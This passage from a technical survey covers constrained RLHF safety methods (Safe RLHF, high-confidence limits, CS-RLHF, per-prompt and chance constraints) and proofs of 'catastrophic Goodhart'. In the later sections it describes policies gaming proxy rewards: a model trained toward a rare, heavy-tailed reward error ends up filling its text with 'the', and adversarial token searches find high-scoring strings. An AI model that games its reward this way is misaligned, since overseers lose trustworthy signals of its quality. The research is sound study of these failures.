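The setting $d$ makes the limit stricter. Average cost had to be at most 0 in the first round of training and at most −3 in the second and third. During training, the multiplier follows the rule

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \eta\, \lambda_k\, J_C,$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. With $\eta = 0.04$, as in the later rounds, and an average cost 2 points above the limit, one update raises a multiplier of 1 by 8%. It raises a multiplier of 0.1 by only 0.8%, so the system reacts slowly after a long period of safe behaviour.

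A KL penalty with β = 0.1 remained in the objective. Half of it went into the reward and half into the cost, and the algorithm then divided the total by $1 + \lambda$. Apart from PPO's clipping, the training signal for each response was therefore

$$\frac{r - \lambda c}{1 + \lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2} \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Relative to the raw helpfulness reward, the effective KL coefficient is $0.05(1+\lambda)$. It is 0.1 when the multiplier λ is 1 and 0.2 when λ is 3, so a larger multiplier also keeps the model closer to its reference. But each round used the previous round's final model as the reference, so the penalty did not measure the total distance from the original model.

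Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of its responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds of training. In human comparisons, the final model also rated much higher for helpfulness. The multiplier doesn't account for all of this improvement, because from the second round onwards researchers attacked the model and added the successful prompts to the training data. In a narrower comparison, Dai and colleagues relabelled the first-round answers with one overall preference and trained on that. Helpfulness rose, but harmlessness improved much less than with separate scores. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports the same advantage for separate scores on other models of the Llama family.

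### Why a limit on the average can mislead

If Safe RLHF's training succeeds, the average cost of responses to its training prompts, as scored by the learned cost model, is within the limit. Very safe answers can therefore offset harmful ones. If 90% of responses have a cost of −5 and 10% have a cost of +10, the average is −3.5, which satisfies the limit of −3 even though one response in ten is plainly harmful.

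The same problem arises when developers measure how far fine-tuning has worsened a model's behaviour on a set of safety prompts. Let the worsening on a prompt be the fall, in nats, in the log probability of a known safe answer. If 5% of the prompts worsen by 1 nat and the rest stay put, the mean is

$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0 = 0.05 \text{ nats}.$$

This model meets a limit of 0.05 on the mean, although on one prompt in twenty the safe answer has only 37% of its former probability. A model that worsened by 10 nats on one prompt in 200 would also meet the limit, although the safe answer to that prompt would be about 22,000 times less likely. Improvements on other prompts can offset even larger losses. If a model worsens by 10 nats on 5% of prompts and improves by 0.48 nats on the others, the mean is only 0.044.

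In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove by construction that, for any limit μ on the mean worsening across prompts and any threshold τ above it, a fraction α of prompts can exceed τ without breaking the limit as long as ατ < μ. Conversely, if no prompt improves, Markov's inequality limits the fraction above τ to at most the mean divided by τ. A mean of 0.05 nats therefore allows almost half of all prompts to worsen by more than 0.1 nats. Keeping that fraction below 5% by limiting the mean alone requires a limit of 0.005 nats.

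### High-confidence limits

Even where an average is the right quantity to limit, developers can only estimate it from a sample of prompts, and a sample can look safe by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with the Seldonian framework, a family of algorithms that may return an unacceptable solution only with a probability the user has set in advance. They divide the prompts into a training set and a test set. Training uses a deliberately pessimistic limit,

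$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[c] + w_\delta\, \hat{\sigma}[c] \le \tau,$$

where $\hat{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the costs in the sample and $w_\delta$ is a safety margin. The margin is wide because an optimiser that checks the same data thousands of times will find models that only seem to pass. The trained model then has to pass a test on the $m$ prompts held back:

$$\bar{c} + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\, \frac{\hat{\sigma}}{\sqrt{m}} \le \tau.$$

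Here $\bar{c}$ is the average cost on those prompts and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If the model fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developers can go back to the earlier model. For δ = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 5, the average must be at least 0.10 below the limit with 4,000 prompts, or about 0.65 below with 100.

The theorem guarantees that the algorithm returns a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit with probability at most δ. It assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples, and that users send the same mix of prompts as in training. An attacker who finds new phrasings breaks the second assumption, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge. The guarantee covers only an average, so responses to 5% of prompts can be as bad as before.

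Whether a language model meets a safety limit depends on the cost model's scale. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on rankings alone and left out the term that Safe RLHF uses to separate harmful from harmless answers at zero. Adding 5 to every score would leave their training loss unchanged, but it would raise a language model's average cost from −3 to 2, which fails a limit of zero. High statistical confidence that the average is below zero therefore doesn't establish how many answers are harmful.

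In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and δ = 0.1, the algorithm never returned a model that broke the limit. That result is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. Every candidate passed the held-out test, so the trials never showed it stopping an unsafe model. In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues tried each of five limits once with Llama-3.2-3B. Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, whereas the high-confidence method met all five.

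### A fixed penalty on violations

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, abandoned the moving multiplier. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda \max\{J_C(\pi),\, 0\} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $J_R$ is the average reward, $J_C$ is the average cost minus its limit, and λ stays fixed throughout training. The penalty is zero while the average is within its limit and grows in proportion to any excess. An ordinary weighted cost, by contrast, goes on rewarding lower cost after the model has met the limit.

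Their main theorem concerns the objective without the KL term. Let $v$ be the amount by which the best policy $\hat{\pi}$ exceeds the limit, and let $\pi_c$ be the best policy that respects it. Since $\hat{\pi}$ scores at least as high as $\pi_c$, which incurs no penalty,

$$J_R(\hat{\pi}) - \lambda v \ge J_R(\pi_c), \qquad \text{so} \qquad v \le \frac{J_R(\hat{\pi}) - J_R(\pi_c)}{\lambda}.$$

If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the excess is at most $R_{\max}/\lambda$. With rewards from 0 to 10, keeping the excess below 0.01 takes λ = 1,000. Pandit and colleagues state the same bound for rewards that can also be negative, but the numerator can then reach $2R_{\max}$, so λ has to be twice as large as they say. In practice they chose a moderate λ by experiment, without using $R_{\max}$, so "certifiable" describes an ideal optimum and not the models they trained.

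The guarantee again applies to the average over training prompts, but Pandit and colleagues measure safety differently. They trained a classifier on 2,500 prompt–response pairs that people had labelled safe or unsafe, and they use its estimated probability that a response is unsafe as the cost. They argue that Safe RLHF's cost model can misjudge harmless answers because it is trained on rankings. Five answers to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels, so a harmless answer that repeatedly loses to even safer ones can end up with a positive cost. They also found that the cost model was oversensitive to keywords, scoring "You can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick; call a locksmith or wait" as unsafe.

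Of CS-RLHF's responses to 1,000 prompts, the new judge classified 898 as safe. Human experts agreed about 842 of those and considered the other 56 unsafe. Safe RLHF's cost model classified only 230 as safe, and the experts agreed about 217. Both judges were right about 94% of the time when they classified a response as safe, but the older one rejected at least 625 responses that the experts considered safe.

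People who compared the two systems' answers to 1,172 prompts preferred CS-RLHF for harmlessness 677 times and Safe RLHF 455 times. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's safety training, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22. The jailbreak figures come from the cost model that supplied CS-RLHF's training signal, so they probably overstate its safety.

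### Limits on every prompt

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, replace the average with a separate limit for each prompt. Their safety task is

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim H}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi(\text{refusal} \mid x) \ge \varepsilon_U \;\text{ for every unsafe } x, \quad \pi(\text{refusal} \mid x) \le \varepsilon_H \;\text{ for every safe } x,$$

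where $H$ is a set of ordinary, helpful conversations. The reference is a helpful but unsafe model. The KL term therefore preserves usefulness on harmless prompts and plays no part in handling dangerous ones, where the constraints force the model away from anything unsafe that the reference would do.

Pandit and colleagues had rejected limits on individual samples because enforcing them would mean controlling the worst possible response, which they thought would make training brittle. Hounie and colleagues avoid this by limiting the probability of a harmful response to each prompt, so such responses can remain possible if they are rare enough.

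Each training example has its own multiplier, which grows while that example breaks its limit, so difficult prompts get more weight than easy ones. A single multiplier would weight them all equally. Because penalties and constraints need not be equivalent for neural networks, the method also adds a squared penalty on violations. Some limits may be impossible to meet, for instance because a prompt is mislabelled. A relaxed version therefore lets the limit on example $i$ move from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + u_i$ and adds a penalty proportional to the average of $u_i^2$, so large exceptions are penalized disproportionately.

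An exact solution would meet the limit on every training prompt. Hounie and colleagues rely on tests, not a theorem, to show how well this carries over to new prompts. The constraint uses the probability of a given refusal text instead of a learned judge.

The experiments used a Llama-7B model and about 12,000 safety examples to compare individual limits with a single limit on the average and with a fixed weight. For the worst 5% of test cases, the mean violation was 0.09 with individual limits, 0.31 with the average limit and 0.32 with the fixed weight. Individual limits also kept the model closest to the helpful reference on ordinary prompts, with a divergence of 0.19 nats, compared with 0.38 for the average limit and 1.9 for the fixed weight. The model trained with individual limits refused every held-out unsafe prompt and lost 5% on a measure of helpfulness. With the average limit, reaching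 the same refusal rate reduced helpfulness by 9%.

Tightening the average limit may not eliminate the largest violations. Hounie and colleagues tried this on a different task, ranking search results, and the largest violations remained. Raising the fixed weight shrank moderate violations but left the largest ones almost unchanged.

The relaxed version is less safe but stays closer to the reference. On a second set of prompts, Safe RLHF's cost model classified 96% of responses as harmless with strict individual limits, and 77% and 60% with two degrees of relaxation, while the divergence fell from 0.2 to 0.12 and 0.087 nats. Pandit and colleagues found that this kind of model rejects too many harmless answers, so the percentages may be too low.

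### A cap on the share of safety examples that worsen

Entesari and Fazlyab allow a few prompts to get worse but limit how many. For a safety prompt $x_i$ with a known safe answer $y_i$, they define the worsening as

$$\Delta_i = \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i) - \ln \pi(y_i \mid x_i).$$

If the safe answers were samples from the reference model, the average of $\Delta_i$ would estimate the forward KL divergence. Entesari and Fazlyab take them from a public dataset and require that

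$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i > \tau\} \le \alpha.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when the worsening exceeds τ and zero otherwise, so at most a fraction α of the examples may worsen by more than τ. This is called a chance constraint. Hounie and colleagues object that it treats all violations alike, so the violations it permits can be arbitrarily severe.

The indicator jumps from zero to one and gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace it with a ramp that is never lower:

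$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \max\{1 + s(\Delta_i - \tau),\, 0\} \le \alpha.$$

Any model that satisfies this also satisfies the original cap. Their experiments used τ = 0.1, s = 10 and α = 0.05. With those values, the expression inside the maximum simplifies to $10\Delta_i$, and the constraint becomes

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \max\{\Delta_i,\, 0\} \le 0.005.$$

The constraint they tested is also a limit on an average, but unlike the usual one, it doesn't let improvements offset failures. It is strict enough that meeting it guarantees the 5% cap, by Markov's inequality. The earlier example, where 5% of prompts worsen by 1 nat, would just satisfy the cap but exceeds this limit tenfold. The ramp partly answers the objection about severity because larger violations add more to the average.

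### Correcting the gradient

To enforce the limit during training, the method alters each update. Let $L$ be the loss on the new task and let $g$ be the left side of the ramp constraint minus α, so that $g \le 0$ means the model is within its limit. Ordinary training moves the parameters in the direction $-\nabla L$. The method looks for the closest direction $d$ that satisfies

$$\nabla g \cdot d \le -\kappa g,$$

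where κ is a positive constant. The solution is

$$d = -\nabla L - \lambda^* \nabla g, \qquad \lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{-\nabla g \cdot \nabla L + \kappa g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\right\}.$$

Suppose a model has two parameters, training on the task alone would take the step (3, 1), and safety worsens only as the first parameter grows, so $\nabla g = (1, 0)$. If the model is exactly at its safety limit, then $\lambda^* = 3$ and the corrected step is (0, 1). The correction removes the harmful part of the step and keeps the rest. If the original step wouldn't exceed the limit, $\lambda^*$ is zero and the step is unchanged.

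Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to the inverse of the learning rate. To a first approximation, a single step can then reach the limit but can't go past it, and a model that is over the limit has to return in one step. This holds for exact gradients, but their runs estimated the constraint from ten safety examples at a time, so chance errors could take the model past its limit. The extra gradient also roughly doubles the time per step.

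### Tests with harmful training data

Entesari and Fazlyab tested Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first trained each model on 5,000 prompts with safe answers and used the resulting aligned model as the reference. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half from an ordinary task and half harmful requests with harmful answers. The ordinary task was sentiment classification (SST-2), news classification (AG News) or school mathematics (GSM8K). Each fine-tuned model then answered 700 held-out harmful prompts, and a moderation classifier flagged an answer if it gave any category of harm a probability above 0.4.

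The comparison included SafeGrad, the KL-based method from *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. AsFT penalises the part of an update that departs from the direction of the original safety training, and SafeLoRA projects the finished update onto a subspace associated with safety. The table gives the percentage of flagged answers, averaged over three runs for the fine-tuned models.

| Model and task | Aligned model | Plain fine-tuning | SafeGrad | AsFT | SafeLoRA | Chance constraint |
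|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, SST-2 | 35.0 | 54.6 | 44.5 | 37.1 | 36.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen 4B, AG News | 35.0 | 54.5 | 45.0 | 37.4 | 35.8 | 34.0 |
| Qwen 4B, GSM8K | 35.0 | 63.7 | 49.5 | 34.8 | 35.8 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 9B, SST-2 | 54.6 | 67.0 | 60.4 | 52.9 | 53.1 | 53.9 |
| Qwen 9B, AG News | 54.6 | 67.2 | 61.2 | 54.7 | 50.9 | 53.6 |
| Qwen 9B, GSM8K | 54.6 | 68.1 | 61.3 | 52.9 | 50.1 | 54.8 |
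| Llama 8B, SST-2 | 78.6 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 80.0 | 79.4 | 77.6 |
| Llama 8B, AG News | 78.6 | 91.5 | 85.0 | 80.1 | 79.0 | 78.5 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 78.6 | 89.4 | 82.4 | 79.6 | 77.8 | 79.4 |

The chance constraint kept harmful answers close to the aligned model's level in all nine settings. AsFT and SafeLoRA did about as well on this measure. The difference was in how much the models learned. On the two classification tasks, the chance-constrained models reached between 90% and 99% accuracy, and the other methods were mostly in a similar range. Mathematics separated them more clearly, as these accuracies (in percent) show:

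| Model, GSM8K | Aligned model | Plain fine-tuning | SafeGrad | AsFT | SafeLoRA | Chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B | 17.0 | 63.3 | 54.2 | 13.8 | 13.5 | 26.7 |
| Qwen 9B | 25.0 | 30.0 | 31.7 | 23.5 | 25.8 | 32.5 |
| Llama 8B | 17.5 | 35.5 | 35.8 | 20.5 | 17.3 | 26.8 |

Models trained with AsFT and SafeLoRA stayed safe but learned almost no mathematics. Models trained with SafeGrad learned at least as much as those trained with the chance constraint, but the classifier flagged 3 to 14 percentage points more of their answers. Qwen 4B reached less than half the accuracy with the chance constraint that it reached with plain fine-tuning.

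"Preserved safety" means only that the constraint kept the models close to their aligned versions, which were a poor reference. The classifier flagged 35%, 55% and 79% of the aligned models' answers, compared with 43%, 43% and 55% before the alignment step. By this classifier's standard, the alignment step had made two of the three models worse.

The constraint is also narrower than the test. It limits how much less likely 5,000 fixed safe answers become, without using a learned judge, while the classifier scored new answers to other prompts. Meeting the limit therefore does not guarantee a good score on the test. When only a quarter of the GSM8K training data was harmful, the classifier flagged 40.4% of Qwen 4B's answers, five points above the aligned model. On Qwen 9B, the 90th-percentile harm score rose from 0.78 to 0.86 after GSM8K training, while SafeLoRA lowered it to 0.76.

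The main comparison has no baseline with an ordinary limit on average worsening. The tested constraint reduces to a strict one-sided average, so the results don't show that counting violations is better than averaging them strictly. When Entesari and Fazlyab varied the settings for Qwen 4B on SST-2, the flagged share stayed between 30% and 35%. One of these runs, with a flagged share of 30.3%, used a ramp with slope 1. A model can satisfy that constraint only by making most of the safe answers considerably more likely than the reference does, so it requires improvement as well as preservation.

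### Adaptive multipliers and fixed penalties

Researchers disagree about whether the weight on a safety constraint should change during training. Dai and colleagues compared a multiplier that adapts during training with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the multiplier on both goals in GPT-4's evaluations. A multiplier also makes the safety target explicit, because developers set a limit on the harm score and the algorithm finds the weight. The multiplier's recorded values can later serve as evidence in an audit.

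Pandit and colleagues reply that, for such methods, theory guarantees only that the constraint holds on average over training, whereas developers release a single model. In the earlier example of three reachable policies, an algorithm that always found the best policy for the current multiplier would alternate between the aggressive policy and the reference. Its average divergence could meet the limit, but it would never settle on the cautious policy, which solves the problem.

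A penalty that applies only above the limit handles this case. The cautious policy scores 1 and the reference scores 0. The aggressive policy, which has a reward of 4 and exceeds the limit by 3 nats, scores $4 - 3\lambda$, so the cautious policy wins whenever λ is above 1. Dai and colleagues' experiment is therefore not evidence against CS-RLHF, because all seven of their weights applied to the entire cost, not just the excess. But a fixed λ still has to be large enough. At λ = 0.5, the aggressive policy wins with a score of 2.5 and breaks the limit permanently, whereas an adaptive multiplier would keep rising. A very large λ is also a problem, because each update ignores the cost when the latest estimate is below the limit and almost ignores the reward when it is above.

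Pandit and colleagues changed the cost model and the penalty together, so CS-RLHF's better results can't be attributed to the penalty alone. Hounie and colleagues combined adaptive multipliers with a fixed-strength penalty on violations and found that this worked better than multipliers alone. Entesari and Fazlyab made the cleanest comparison, though it tested a different alternative to adaptive multipliers, their gradient correction. They kept their constraint and replaced the correction with an adaptive multiplier. Accuracy stayed within two percentage points on all three tasks. The multiplier version produced more harmful answers on AG News and GSM8K and about as many on SST-2, but it avoided the separate gradient calculation and ran about as fast as training with an ordinary penalty.

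## Proofs that a model can stay close to its reference and still be unsafe

A cost model can be wrong, as a reward model can, so developers who limit harm separately usually keep the KL penalty too. They expect it to limit the effect of these errors, because a model that stays close to a trusted reference should rarely produce outputs that the scores misjudge. Two papers from 2024 describe conditions under which this fails. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that a policy can raise its average proxy reward without limit while its KL divergence from the reference shrinks to zero and its true reward stays the same. Cohen and colleagues prove that a model can be close to an imitator of a trusted person without being close to the person.

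### Heavy and light tails

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as $V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. Their results depend on how often extreme values occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{ax}\, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0.$$

In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, the probability of exceeding $x$ falls at least as fast as some exponential as $x$ grows. Financial returns are a standard example of heavy tails. Power laws are also heavy-tailed, including one where the probability of exceeding $x$ is $x^{-3}$. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually one of them is extreme and the other is ordinary.

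### Unlimited reward at almost no divergence

Suppose the reference policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, and let $p_t$ be the probability that one of its responses scores above some high threshold $t$. We build a new policy that produces such responses with probability $c/t$, where $c$ is any number we choose. Relative probabilities within the high-scoring group, and within the rest, stay the same.

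Each high-scoring response earns more than $t$ and the new policy produces one with probability $c/t$, so for large $t$ the average reward rises by at least about $c$. As the relative probabilities within each group have not changed, only the two-outcome KL divergence remains:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{c}{t} \ln\frac{c/t}{p_t} + \Big(1 - \frac{c}{t}\Big) \ln\frac{1 - c/t}{1 - p_t} \;\le\; \frac{c}{t} \ln\frac{1}{p_t}.$$

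With a heavy tail, for any positive $a$, $p_t$ exceeds $e^{-at}$ once $t$ is large enough. Then $\ln(1/p_t)$ is less than $at$, so the divergence is less than $ac$. Since $a$ can be as small as we like, the divergence goes to zero as the threshold rises, while the gain in reward stays at $c$ or more.

The table shows the divergence for $c = 10$ with two kinds of tail. In the power law, a score exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$, and the average gain is about 15 points in every row. In the exponential distribution, which is light-tailed, the probability is $e^{-x}$ and the gain is 10 points.

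| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding it under the new policy | KL divergence, power law | KL divergence, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

A larger KL coefficient β doesn't help. For any β, the penalty goes to zero along with the divergence, so the objective has no maximum. This is the case in which the sum $Z$ in the formula for the optimal policy is infinite.

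Kwa and colleagues extend the result from distributions of scores to language models. They multiply the probability of each complete response by one of two factors, depending on the response's score. A language model's next-token probabilities can produce any distribution over complete responses, so a policy with these properties exists. The proof does not require the error to be independent of the true reward.

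If the true reward is light-tailed, its average under the new policy approaches its average under the reference policy as the divergence between them goes to zero. The new policy then has an enormous proxy reward but is no better than the model before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

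The theorem shows that a high reward and a low divergence together are no evidence of improvement. It does not show that the new policy is more harmful than the reference. The bad-event bound still holds, and in the last row of the table the two policies behave differently about once in 100,000 responses. However, if the severity of harm is also heavy-tailed, so that a very rare output could do almost unlimited damage, the same construction applied to harm instead of reward gives a policy with arbitrarily large average harm at almost no divergence.

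Training might not find such policies. Kwa and colleagues expect that in an ordinary run with a KL penalty, reward and divergence would more likely both grow, and then the true reward might grow too. They are more worried about runs that hold the divergence at a fixed target. In those runs, a model can raise its proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and they think its quality elsewhere is more likely to fall than the frequency of its exploits. They argue for these predictions informally and do not prove them.

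An experiment tested whether the pattern can appear in practice by fine-tuning Pythia 1B, a small language model, using PPO and a KL penalty adjusted during training to keep the divergence near a target. A reward model's score served as the true reward. The proxy reward was this score plus an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat too often. Later, its completions consisted largely of that word, and the proxy reward passed one billion. Clipping the rewards, which is common in PPO, would have prevented this.

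### What light tails guarantee

With light-tailed rewards, a small divergence allows only a small gain in average reward. If rewards under the reference are normally distributed, a divergence of $K$ nats can raise their average by at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations, which is 0.45 for 0.1 nats and 4.5 for 10 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result. If the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's average true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero. The formula for the optimal policy shows why. It multiplies each response's reference probability by

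$$e^{(V + X)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\, e^{X/\beta}.$$

When the error $X$ is independent of the true reward $V$, the factor $e^{X/\beta}$ has the same average at every value of $V$. It therefore cancels out of the distribution of $V$, which is exactly what it would have been with an error-free reward model. (Both $e^{X/\beta}$ and $e^{V/\beta}$ need finite averages, which at small β requires tails that fall faster than an exponential.) However, some of the KL divergence still comes from raising the error instead of the true reward, and this share is half if $V$ and $X$ are normal with equal variances.

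The contrast between heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors doesn't depend on KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove similar theorems, under slightly stronger conditions, for a policy that samples from the reference and keeps only responses that score above a threshold. They also simulated best-of-N sampling with up to 65,536 samples. With normal errors, the true reward of the chosen sample rose steadily. With most heavy-tailed error distributions, it rose at first and began to fall between 100 and 1,000 samples. With the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, it never rose noticeably above zero.

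### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores looked approximately normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for Llama's text. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor substitute for a reference model's output.

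Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly, using a method that others had developed to find jailbreaks. The best sequence scored about 2.6 points more than Llama's usual text, but its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a divergence of

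$$0.01 \times (1339.7 + \ln 0.01) \approx 13.35 \text{ nats}$$

and would gain only 0.026 points of average reward. With the same 13.35 nats, a policy could instead choose from the top one in 630,000 of Llama's own responses, which would gain far more. For this reward model, the exploit they found was much too improbable to be the cheap kind that the theorem describes.

This evidence is inconclusive because a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove a light-tailed error, and the search covered only a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences.

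Later evidence also suggests that rewards are light-tailed on ordinary outputs. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examines 5,000 scores from a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, for each of two partial solutions to a mathematics problem. The upper tails closely follow a truncated normal distribution. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open reward models often look light-tailed on prompts similar to their training data.

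*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives a reason to treat such measurements cautiously. Zhou used a toxicity classifier to score four language models' responses to 30,000 prompts. On the classifier's 0-to-1 scale, the standard fit suggested very heavy tails, which is impossible for a bounded score. When Zhou converted the scores to log odds and fitted the most extreme 1%, the tails looked light. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to change its tail index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues did not check their estimates for this kind of instability, though Zhou's own data are toxicity scores, not rewards.

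The weight of a reward's tail also depends on the reward's scale. Zhang and colleagues raised proxy rewards to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs, which preserves the order of responses but makes normally distributed scores heavy-tailed. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on these rewards with a KL penalty, and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. As the Qwen model moved away from its reference, the proxy reward generally kept rising, while the score from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

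They also trained a policy to attack a reward model by searching for token strings, often nonsensical, that the model scored highly. With a KL penalty, the policy's rewards had a much heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The theorem by Kwa and colleagues concerns the tail under the reference policy, so this result does not meet its condition. However, the result shows that measurements on ordinary responses can miss outputs that strong optimisation will find.

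*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) measures reward tails separately for each prompt, but its scores lie between 0 and 1, and it uses "heavy tail" to mean that many responses score close to the maximum. Its measurements therefore don't test the condition in the theorem.

### When the error depends on quality

The positive theorem implies that if reward models are light-tailed, training harder should improve the true reward. Experiments have repeatedly shown over-optimisation instead. Kwa and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to the theorem's assumption of independence, which they think real reward models violate.

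They give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. The true reward $V$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so the reward model misjudges mediocre responses and is exactly right about excellent and terrible ones. A response can score above 6 either by being truly excellent, which happens about once in a billion samples, or by being mediocre and lucky, which happens about once in 800. Selecting for high scores therefore selects mediocre responses. As the threshold rises, their average true reward approaches 1 and goes no higher. (Kwa and colleagues put this limit at 0, but the point stands.)

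Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found a similar pattern in real scores. They used six reward models to score 10,000 responses to each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, mostly in mathematics and programming. Correct answers had a higher average score than incorrect ones in 89% of cases, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. If both groups are normally distributed, with means $m_c$ and $m_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c < \sigma_w$, the best incorrect answer overtakes the best correct one at roughly

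$$N = \exp\left(\frac{(m_c - m_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

samples. If correct answers score 2 points higher on average and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, this is $e^8$, or about 3,000 samples. By the earlier correspondence between best-of-N and a KL budget, the trouble begins at around 8 nats. No heavy tail is involved, and a budget below that level would help, but a developer would have to know where it lies.

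### Bounded rewards and stricter penalties

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. A reward of 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing it is already bounded, and developers can clip other rewards to a fixed range. But clipping can erase differences between extreme outcomes, which is a problem when those differences matter. A trading system with clipped rewards, for instance, could receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. A bounded reward can also still contain ordinary errors. In the earlier flawed-reward example, an error of only 2 points made a harmful answer dominant at β = 0.2.

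Zhang and colleagues change the penalty instead. They use the Rényi divergence, which for an order $\rho > 1$ is

$$D_\rho(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\rho - 1} \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\rho - 1}\right].$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\rho$ approaches the KL divergence as $\rho$ approaches 1. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a rare response contributes little even if the new policy has made it far more likely. At order 2, the Rényi divergence averages the ratio itself. In the last row of the table, the new policy makes the highest-scoring responses ten trillion times as likely. The KL divergence for the power law is 0.0003 nats, and the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 18.4 nats.

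They prove that a limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the average proxy reward for a family of heavy tails that includes $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$ but not power laws. In their experiments, the stand-in for the true reward usually rose and then levelled off under Rényi penalties instead of collapsing. However, they used the same coefficient for every order, and the Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so part of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty. The theorem also limits only the proxy reward and does not guarantee that the true reward improves.

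### Closeness to an imitator

The heavy-tail theorems concern errors in the reward. Cohen and colleagues study the case where the reference model only approximates the policy that developers trust. This is usually the case when the reference has been pretrained to predict what people write.

Training an imitator on a person's behaviour makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{person} \,\|\, \text{imitator})$ small, and the KL penalty limits $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{imitator})$. The divergence that matters for safety is $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{person})$, which neither step controls because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. If the imitator gives a probability of 1% to an action that the person never performs, a policy that matches the imitator exactly has infinite KL divergence from the person. The policy can also amplify the imitator's mistake, since a KL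 budget of 1 nat lets it perform that action 36% of the time.

### Why new situations weaken the constraint

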